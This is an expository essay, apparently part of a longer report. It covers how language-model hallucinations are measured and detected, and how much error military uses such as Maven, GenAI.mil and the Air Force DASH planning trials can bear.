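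OpenAI's own hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra is far lower than AA-Omniscience would suggest. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the first versions of the launch announcement gave a rate of 4.2%, and a version archived about two hours later gave 2%. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4%. The apparent improvement between the two models therefore grew from about threefold to nearly fivefold, and OpenAI continued to revise the figure. On AA-Omniscience, the three lowest rates at the time were 1%, 12% and 13%, all for other models, so GPT-6 Astra's was at least 13%. Both figures may be correct, since the two tests measure different things.

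AA-Omniscience uses deliberately difficult questions, so its rates don't predict how often a model will be wrong in everyday work. They are more useful for comparing how models behave at the limits of their knowledge.

### Whether the wording gives a guess away

A model can also answer but signal doubt, with words such as "I think" or "might". If it did this reliably, readers could ignore the doubtful answers instead of relying on the model to decline. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this without being asked to. They put 142 factual questions to five models with public weights, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Each question had a complete version and one that omitted its subject. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

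The sensible reply to the second version is to ask which chief. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer for 33.7% of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned an assumption or the missing information.

Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were correct (11.1%), but their wording was still a weak signal of error. Its AUROC was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counted as half.

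Hedging has little practical value as a signal of error. Discarding every hedged answer in the study would remove about 17% of the answers and lower the error rate only from 44% to 40%. When the models answered wrongly, they hedged about as often on incomplete questions, where they had to guess the subject, as on complete ones (27.3% against 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance).

The share of wrong answers given without a hedge would probably be lower in a stronger test of current systems. The five models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, half of the questions were incomplete by design, and 14 questions referred to answer options that the models could not see. Answers with mild qualifiers such as "likely" also counted as unhedged. Still, every model left most of its wrong answers unhedged, from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super.

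The study also ran into the scoring problem. Its two human raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and they agreed so closely that the usual consistency check did not reveal the mistake. Sadi and colleagues found it in a later review and reclassified 247 replies as abstentions.

### Errors a model does not suspect

Abstention works well when a model has lower confidence on the questions it is likely to get wrong. In the example of 100 questions, the model's confidence separated the 70 it could answer correctly from the 30 it couldn't, so it avoided every error by declining the 30. Now suppose that five of the 70 answers are misconceptions, given with the same confidence as the 65 correct ones. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the model scores 65 − 15 = 50 instead of 70. No confidence threshold can remove the five errors without also removing the 65 correct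 answers.

The four-model experiment suggests that such errors are common. After the check for agreement, Gemini 3 Pro was still wrong on 9% of all questions, or about 13% of those it answered. The share was 25% for GPT-5, 29% for Grok 4 and 37% for Claude Opus 4.5. In most of these cases the model had presumably given the same false answer twice, although it may sometimes have judged two different answers to be consistent. SimpleQA's questions are hard, but these results are still a reason not to treat a repeated answer as confirmed.

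The check also left many questions unanswered. Gemini 3 Pro went from declining about 1% of the questions to declining 30%, and it lost 10 correct answers for every 19 errors it avoided. The other three models declined between 44% and 49%. This trade-off is poor for a quiz but very good for a question about a drug dose, provided that the person asking can wait or find the answer elsewhere.

Stricter thresholds will therefore keep removing errors that a model makes with low confidence, along with more and more correct answers, but will leave the errors it makes with high confidence. A model that has learned the wrong birthday from its training data will give it confidently every time, and correcting that takes information from outside the model.

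## Reducing hallucination by looking up and checking

Retrieval gives the model outside documents to answer from. Other methods add no facts and only try to identify answers that need checking, by comparing repeated answers to the same question, examining the network's internal activity or asking other models.

### Answering from documents

Retrieval software cuts an archive into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the prompt. A newly filed document can therefore correct an outdated answer without anyone retraining the model. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that, in hospitals, retrieval also allows answers to show their sources and allows the system to refuse more safely when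 the approved sources contain no evidence.

The retrieved passages change the model's probabilities but do not determine its answer. Suppose an archive holds two accurate reports, one placing the 3rd Battalion at a depot on Monday and the other recording a fuel delivery there on Tuesday. A model might misread the first and put the battalion there on Tuesday. It might combine the two and write that the battalion took on fuel, which neither report supports. Or it might add that the battalion has 600 soldiers, a typical figure from its training data. Any of these sentences could carry a citation to a real document and so look more trustworthy than an answer from memory. The search itself can also go wrong, for example by returning reports on another army's 3rd Battalion.

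Developers can add a module that compares each finished statement with a reference collection, a remedy surveyed in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025). *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such checks depend heavily on search speed and on what the collection covers. The checks are weakest when a statement is about a building that nobody has reported on before.

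*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) retested 14 published methods on two small open models. It first sorted the models' errors by asking each question about ten ways, varying the wording, instructions and sampling settings. Of the questions the models got wrong, they answered 62% correctly in at least one variant. Another 36% were persistent errors, where the models never answered correctly or expressed doubt. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors they flagged, while the others corrected almost none. Even 20% is low for methods meant to supply missing facts, and the researchers suspect that the added material often lacked the fact the model needed. However, only three of the 14 methods used outside knowledge, and larger models may make better use of it.

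*Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes systems that save time by retrieving documents only when the model's probabilities suggest uncertainty. If the model has learned a wrong birthday and gives it with full confidence, such a system would not run a search.

### Comparing answers by meaning

The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai showed that it was guessing, because they disagreed. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this kind of disagreement into a measurement. Their software asks a model the same question ten times and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, the semantic entropy is then

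H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If all ten answers name Portugal as the home of fado music, H is zero, however differently the model words them. The three birthdays give ln 3, or about 1.10, the highest possible value for three answers. The software flags questions with high entropy, and the system can then decline to answer or look for a document.

Without the grouping, a model that gives the same fact in many different wordings would look uncertain. The grouping can also go wrong. When one model was asked for the launch date of a television service, it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software counted these as different answers and so treated a correct answer as doubtful.

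Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Ranking answers by semantic entropy gave an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning. Semantic entropy is therefore a useful filter, but given one correct and one incorrect answer, it ranks them the wrong way round about one time in five.

Later versions mostly refine the grouping or reduce the computation needed. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) lists several, including kernel language entropy, which accounts for how far apart the groups are in meaning. Another version estimates the entropy from the network's internal activity during a single run, so it doesn't need five to ten times the usual computation. According to *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, these estimates have a correlation of 0.82 with the full measure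 and take less than a millisecond per token.

The method's main problem, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, is that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong. None of these versions solves that problem. In a pilot study for *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama model gave identical answers in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations. The proposed remedy is to train models to vary their answers more when they are unsure. That may expose some guesses, but it should do little about a falsehood the model has learned as firmly as a fact.

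The problem may grow as models improve. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared nine models from the Qwen and Llama families. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied from run to run, but about as many repeated errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

Long answers have a related weakness. Once a model has invented a brigade, it can then name a commander and a headquarters that fit the invention. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on false claims made by four small Qwen models. It was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in each series. There were also nearly four times as many of these later claims, so semantic entropy was a weaker signal for most of the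 errors.

### Reading the network's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that estimates from a network's internal activity whether an answer is false. At each layer, the network represents each token as a list of numbers, u. A linear probe multiplies these by a list of weights, w, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(false) = σ(w · u)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers find w by training the probe on answers that someone has already marked as true or false. As *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) explains, a probe can make its estimate before the model has written any of its answer.

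*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested probes that detect invented entities, such as people or places, in long answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The probes had an AUC of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long texts. If the scores for real and invented names follow bell curves of equal width, such a probe could catch about 79% of the invented names while wrongly flagging 21% of the real ones. In a report with 95 real names and 5 invented ones, it would flag about four of the invented names and 20 of the real ones. An analyst could check those 24 names in an afternoon but not in two minutes.

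Probes can also be used to look for the typical failure of retrieval, a claim that goes beyond its source. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.98 on news summaries for a probe reading a Gemma model with nine billion weights. F1 is high only if a detector finds most of the unsupported passages and raises few false alarms. The best score with the same model on a set of artificial contradictions was 0.70, so results on one kind of text are a poor guide to results on another.

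Tan and colleagues also compared detectors on errors that vary from one answer to the next and errors that a model repeats every time. The ranges below cover four models and two sets of questions, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | AUROC on varying errors | AUROC on repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
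| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe tested on the kind of question it was trained on | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe tested on another kind of question | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| First probe combined with a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the way Tan and colleagues chose the repeated errors, since they picked cases in which every answer agreed. The other rows are more informative. Every method does worse on repeated errors, but the probes remain well above chance, so the network's activity carries some information that its answers do not. Kim, Gal and colleagues likewise found internal signals the best measure of uncertainty for errors that survive rewording. (They call these errors "confabulations", a word that Farquhar and colleagues reserve for errors that vary between runs.)

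Probes need access to the network's internal numbers, which companies selling closed models seldom give customers. They also need labelled examples that resemble the cases they will be used on. Farquhar and colleagues found that a trained detector of this kind did worse when its training questions came from a different collection than its test questions.

### Guarantees from past cases

Conformal methods produce a list of possible answers with a guaranteed minimum chance of including the right one. Suppose analysts know the true vehicle type in 99 past pictures. For each picture, they calculate a score that rises as the model's confidence in the true type falls, and they use the 90th-lowest score as a cut-off. For a new picture, the software lists every type with a score at or below the cut-off. If the new picture comes from the same source as the old ones, its true type's score is equally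 likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the 99 earlier scores, so the list will include the true type at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor model, although its lists will be long.

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) applied such a method to professional texts. Sets designed to include the right answer 90% of the time did so in 94% and 90% of new cases. Rewording the text made little difference, but changing the order of the evidence affected the results, which would matter to an intelligence unit whose reports arrive in no particular order.

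The guarantee depends on future cases resembling past ones. If an army hides missile launchers under tankers' covers, as in the earlier example, the 99 old pictures no longer represent the new ones, and the 90% figure is no longer justified. The software still labels its lists 90% and gives no warning. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) treats hallucination detection as a statistical test and compares it to spotting inputs unlike the training data. But an input can look familiar even when the correct answer for it has changed.

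Even when conditions stay the same, the 90% is an average over all cases. If 95% of vehicles are trucks and 5% are launchers, a method could include the right answer for 94% of the trucks and only 14% of the launchers and still reach 90% overall. Analysts can set a separate cut-off for each type, but then they need enough confirmed pictures of launchers.

### Checks that fail together

Suppose three checks each miss 5% of false claims, and any one of them can stop a claim. If their misses are independent, a false claim gets past all three with probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If they always miss the same claims, the probability stays at 5%, or 1 in 20.

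Real checks fall in between. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this as a shared failure that sometimes affects every checker at once. Suppose all three checks in the example rely on the same forged report for 2% of false claims, and their other misses are independent. Each check still misses 5% of false claims in total, but all three now miss the same claim about 2% of the time. Improving the individual checks would hardly change this figure, because almost all of it comes from the forged report.

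Different language models share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

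Some of those errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people were divided. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a different task, choosing the better of two replies.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 71 models answering multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was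 right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting could not identify which one.

Tan and colleagues' results are more encouraging. A larger Llama model kept making the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model kept repeating an error. Their questions did not come with a few tempting wrong options, and they counted an overlap only when the second model was consistently wrong in the same way. A second model is therefore worth consulting, preferably a larger one from another developer. If it disagrees, that is a good reason to investigate, but agreement is much weaker evidence than the multiplication suggests.

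### A million steps without an error

Voting can be very effective when errors are nearly independent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that made one error per thousand moves would have practically no chance of finishing.

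The researchers split the puzzle into single moves. For each move, a fresh run of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, received the rules, the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The software collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

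where k is the required lead. With p at 0.999 and k at 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, which gives a 99.9% chance of completing the whole puzzle. The system did complete it without an error.

Before the full run, the researchers tried the model twice on 10,000 of the moves, and it got none wrong both times. They also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, which reduced the number of moves where errors coincided, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

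The method works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. Suppose a model given a picture of a warehouse has a 40% chance of correctly identifying it as a food store and a 60% chance of calling it an arms depot. Requiring the same three-vote lead reduces the chance of the right answer from 40% to 23%, and the wrong answer now has the support of a vote. More votes would reduce that chance further. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states more generally that, with enough samples from one model, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

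The model also had everything it needed to solve the puzzle, including the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues describe their result as a test of carrying out a plan, and leave open how many important problems people can divide into such small steps. A staff could probably divide the conversion of a thousand grid references in this way. But splitting up the task of deciding what a building is used for does not make it easier if the picture lacks the answer.

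### What a detector can learn from true statements

All these detectors make mistakes. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied whether a better one could avoid them, using the same mathematical set-up as the work on generating valid strings. A detector sees true statements one at a time and can check whether the model can produce any given statement. After each new statement, it must guess whether the model ever produces a false one. It succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point on, however late.

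The earlier example of serial numbers shows the difficulty. The series is either complete or missing exactly one number, and the model being tested can produce every number, so it hallucinates only if a number is missing. Suppose the detector has seen many valid numbers but not 7. If 7 never appears, the detector must eventually conclude that the model hallucinates. An adversary can wait for that moment, reveal that 7 is valid, and then hold back another number. If the adversary repeats this forever, every number eventually appears. The model was therefore never wrong, yet the detector raises infinitely many false alarms.

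Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can learn to recognize hallucinations from true statements alone exactly when a program could identify the whole set of true statements from the same examples. Such identification is usually impossible, so detecting hallucinations is harder in this setting than generating valid statements, even though people usually expect checking to be easier than producing.

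With labelled errors, detection becomes possible for every countable collection of languages. If the detector sees every possible statement in turn, each marked true or false, it only has to check whether the model can produce any of those marked false. Finding one shows that the model hallucinates, and if the model does hallucinate, a false statement that it can produce must eventually come up. This result fits the experience with probes, which are trained on labelled errors.

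Both results concern whether a detector can be perfect given unlimited time. A detector could still catch most errors despite the negative result. The positive result puts no limit on how long the detector may take to be right, so a verdict of "no hallucination" means only that it has found none so far. The detector also judges the model as a whole, whereas an analyst wants to know whether a particular sentence is hallucinated. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong. Both questions would be difficult for armed forces, because they often never learn what was in a building they struck or a truck they let pass.

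### Proofs and cargo

Mathematical proofs can be checked without relying on examples. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a mathematician or a model writes out a statement and its proof in full detail. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against fixed logical rules. If a model invents a theorem and relies on it, the kernel rejects the proof because the invented theorem has no proof of its own. The model may produce a thousand faulty attempts before a correct one, but its users lose only time. The kernel's result does not depend on how confident the model was or whether other models agreed with it.

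*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) similarly contrasts checks that are logically sound at each step with debates between models, where a message can be persuasive but wrong.

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Someone who tries to prove a fact about all positive numbers but mistakenly writes the condition "greater than 5 and less than 3" will get a valid proof that applies to no numbers. People still have to check the statement themselves, but it is usually much shorter than the proof.

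Software cannot work out from a set of rules what a ship is carrying, but it can check some of what a model writes about the ship, such as whether a cited report exists and contains the quoted words, or whether the ship could have sailed between two reported positions in the time available. These checks are easy to run and catch some invented claims. A false claim about the cargo can still pass all of them if the ship's manifest is false.

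Writing the argument in formal logic would not solve this. Suppose a model reasons that every ship loading at berth 4 carries rocket fuel, that this ship loaded at berth 4, and that it therefore carries rocket fuel. A proof checker would accept that the conclusion follows from the premises, but it cannot check whether the berth also handles fertiliser. Similarly, confirming that a building is a barracks requires recent evidence of who uses it, which a dozen models cannot get from the same old photograph of its roof.

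## How much error different military uses can bear

A false sentence in a draft memo usually costs someone a correction, while a false line in a target list can kill people before anyone notices it. An error rate that suits one military task can therefore be far too high for another. A rough way to compare tasks is

expected harm = outputs used × share that are false × share of errors nobody catches × harm per uncaught error

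The table arranges military uses by how few steps separate a false output from physical harm. The examples are illustrations, not real cases.

| Use | A possible hallucination | What must happen before it hurts anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | A budget report cites a repair contract that does not exist | Someone makes a bad decision because of the report, often weeks later |
| Translation and summary | "The convoy will not move tonight" loses its "not" | A reader acts without going back to the original |
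| Intelligence analysis | A summary adds a missile unit to a base where the sources mention only trucks | Other analysts accept it and planners build on it |
| Planning | A plan relies on a refuelling aircraft that is not at the airfield | A commander approves the plan and crews carry it out |
| Target selection | An entry describes a food store as an arms depot | An officer approves the strike |
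| Weapon control | A model describes a bus as an armoured vehicle and fires | Nothing more |

An error made in a low-risk use can also end up in a high-risk one. A clerk may ask a chatbot to summarise an old property register, and an analyst may later copy the summary into a target file, where nothing shows that it was written for routine paperwork.

### What armed forces are using

Most American military use of generative AI is at the top of the table. GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial chatbots, opened in December 2025 for back-office work and similar tasks. Harper (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the defence department's 3 million staff had used the portal, about 500,000 used generative AI almost every day, and staff had created 100,000 agents with the portal. Graham (2026) gives a higher figure from the same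 month in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Hale (2026) reports in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that officials have boasted of using AI to write reports to Congress.

If each of the 500,000 daily users read ten answers a day, and 1% of the answers contained a false statement that mattered, staff would receive 50,000 such answers daily. Most would waste time or money at worst, but that may change as the models spread. Oliverio (2026) reports in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* that ChatGPT's military version already handles controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The department also plans to put leading models on its secret and top-secret networks, where people do intelligence work and planning.

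The public evidence on intelligence summaries and planning consists largely of contracts. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists several, including one for hosting Anthropic's Claude on a classified cloud from November 2024 to support intelligence summaries. Another is for Thunderforge, a prototype intended to draft operations plans and simulate alternatives, first for the US commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

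The best-known system for target selection is the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. It is a decision-support system, so it gives people information or recommendations but does not itself release a weapon. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It could then identify a target, suggest which unit should attack it and with what weapon, and produce a new target list from the damage reports. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000 in September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

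Reports differ in how much of this they attribute to Claude. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, drawing on the Washington Post and the Guardian, describes a system that suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. The Brennan Center adds that the Pentagon was reportedly using AI to assess whether strikes were legal. Defense One (2026) says Claude was only one part of the Maven system. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from military work and turned to other companies, including OpenAI.

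The officials Harper and Klare quote describe Maven's speed and the number of targets, but not how often its suggestions were wrong. Klare reports that officers are supposed to review every target before a strike, so Maven belongs in the fifth row of the table, not the sixth.

US policy is to move faster in every row of the table. The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026. It was one of three memoranda issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). AFCEA lists the strategy's seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil. Others aim at AI-guided swarms, agents for managing battles and turning intelligence into weapons faster, according to the Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy*.

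Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave officials 30 days to define "AI deployment velocity metrics" for the projects and asked for reports at least monthly after that, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. AFCEA describes an approach in which failure speeds up learning. That approach is sensible for office software, where users can complain about a failure and have it corrected. In targeting, a failure may kill someone, and the people who chose the target may never learn that they were wrong.

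Drinkall concentrates on the United States because it offers the most public evidence, but he notes that Britain has tried language models in training and intelligence tools, and that China has made AI in military planning a national priority. His source for China dates from 2019, so it is evidence of an ambition, not of a system in use today. Israel has used a system called Lavender to pick out alleged militants in Gaza. Responsible Statecraft reports that Israeli forces largely ignored the system's 10% false-positive rate.

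### Detectors and language models in one system

Lavender classifies people and does not compose text, so its mistakes are misclassifications, not hallucinations. Maven contains both software that classifies and software that composes text. It began in 2017 with computer vision programs that find objects in drone footage, and Claude was added only in late 2024.

A correct detection can still lead to a mistaken strike, as one of Maven's early detections may show. In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, Maven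 correctly detected the vehicle, but the men in it were misidentified. A detector with no false alarms would then have led to the same strike.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) analyzes strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and finds no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The rise reported in the title cannot be attributed to Maven, because the number of strikes that used it in those years is still secret. The systems were also detectors, so their record cannot be used to estimate how often a language model invents things.

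The two kinds of software can fail together. Suppose a detector marks two vehicles as missile launchers with a score of 0.7, and a language model then writes "two missile launchers are at the site." The summary omits the detector's uncertainty. Raising the detector's threshold would pass fewer doubtful detections to the language model, but the model could still omit the uncertainty about the rest.

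### Ten targets among ten thousand objects

A detector with impressive test results can still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose an area contains 10,000 objects, of which 10 are real targets. The detector finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It produces 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve is real.

The problem is that real targets are rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were targets, the same detector would produce 900 true alerts and 90 false ones, so ten alerts in eleven would be true. A detector that performs well at a front crowded with targets can therefore become unreliable over a city, even with the same software. To make nine alerts in ten true in the first example, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01%.

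A second check can do the same job. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about 8 true alerts and 1 false one will pass both checks. But if both checks mistake the same long civilian trucks for launchers, most of the false alerts will pass too. Kohli's panel of nine language models was worth only about two independent votes, which is a reason not to assume independence.

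The same arithmetic applies to a vision-language model that searches 10,000 pictures for launchers. Its false alerts can also be harder to dismiss, because the model may describe launch tubes or a crew that are not in the picture.

Because of this arithmetic, a figure such as Lavender's 10% means little unless we know what it is a percentage of. Suppose, again for illustration, that 2,000 of 100,000 men are militants and a system flags 1,800 of them. If 10% of the people it flags are civilians, it has flagged 200 civilians. If it flags 10% of all civilians, which is what statisticians call a 10% false-positive rate, it has flagged 9,800.

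### Twenty steps in a row

Planning a strike involves many separate steps, such as locating the target, checking its identity, choosing a weapon and working out fuel and timing. If a plan takes twenty steps and each is 99% reliable, all twenty are right with probability

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

so about 18% of plans contain at least one error. For 99% of plans to be free of errors, each step would have to be about 99.95% reliable.

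This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If they all came from one shared fault, such as an outdated map, they would occur together and 99% of plans would be free of errors. If no plan ever contained more than one error, 80% would be free of them. Shared faults make long chains somewhat more reliable, but they make cross-checks much less reliable.

The 18% does not measure how many plans would kill the wrong people, because errors differ in their consequences. A wrong fuel figure may only make a crew turn back. But if the first step identifies the wrong building, a well-chosen weapon and an accurate route will then destroy it. Voting, which Meyerson and colleagues used on a million-step puzzle, could make the fuel figure more reliable but may not help to identify the building.

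### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

Suppose an armed force wants evidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, testers need enough trials to make this chance 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

To show a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or more if they allow for one failure.

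| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 matters in a modern air campaign, because it would mean about one wrong target on average among 13,000. If all 13,000 targets in Iran had been correct, that would show only that the error rate was below about 1 in 4,300. The White House called all of them legitimate, but a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab on the first day.

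Thirty thousand trials would be a lot of work but not impossible. If an expert needs ten minutes to check each result, the checking takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years for one person. It is much harder to make the trials representative of the cases the system will handle in use.

Wars are rare and differ from one another, so testers have to rely on old records and exercises. Old records show old equipment, and the enemy will change its behaviour once it knows what the software looks for. Exercises leave out some of what happens in a real war. Testers also need to know the correct answer for each case, but after a real strike they may have only a picture of rubble. Since Maven can also process the damage reports, an early mistake about a building may affect the assessment of the strike.

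Thousands of outputs may also amount to only a few independent trials. A program that attempts the same 20 problems 300 times each produces 6,000 results, but they provide little evidence about how it would do on a different problem. Even if it never fails on those 20, the results show with 95% confidence only that its failure rate on such problems is below about 14%. The evidence also weakens with each new model, because trials of one model do not establish how another will behave. The Pentagon added both Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil in August 2026 alone.

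Testers can get by with fewer trials if they test a model and a check on its output separately. If the model errs less than once in 100 uses and the check misses fewer than 1 in 100 of those errors, the combined failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Showing each of these rates takes only about 300 trials without a failure, and testers can plant false claims for the check to find. This is an advantage of managing errors over trying to eliminate them. But the planted claims have to be as hard to catch as the model's own errors, and a false claim from a forged report may fool both the model and the person checking it.

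### The Air Force's planning trials

The most relevant public experiments are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each sprint, software teams work with military operators for about two weeks to build planning tools. The tools suggest courses of action, meaning alternative ways to carry out a mission.

In DASH 2, in July 2025, six company teams and one Air Force team built tools for choosing an aircraft or other platform and a weapon for each target. Crews without the tools attempted the same task. DASH 3, that September, added operators from Canada and Britain and required longer plans that could combine air, space and cyber operations.

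| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the software | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Time for people alone | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Usable options from the software | About as accurate as people; 70% for one tool | 97% for the best tool |
| Usable options from people alone | No separate figure | 48% |

The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, who gave the times for DASH 2. He also said that the software produced 10 options while the people produced three, but that not all of the 10 would have worked. One kind of mistake was picking a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather, which can block the sensor's view.

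The headline calls such mistakes hallucinations, but the term fits only if the tool made a false statement, such as that the sky was clear. If it left the weather out, it made a poor recommendation without stating anything false. The remedies differ too, since a planning tool that omits the weather needs a weather feed and a rule for using it rather than better estimates of its own uncertainty.

The official account is more enthusiastic. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. This is encouraging because it suggests that many of the errors had a single cause that engineers could remove. But it also means that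 the errors were far from independent, so the 6,000 solutions are much weaker evidence than 6,000 independent ones would be. The article also states that the software generated 30 times as many options as people did. The general's figures give about three times as many, so the two counts probably cover different things.

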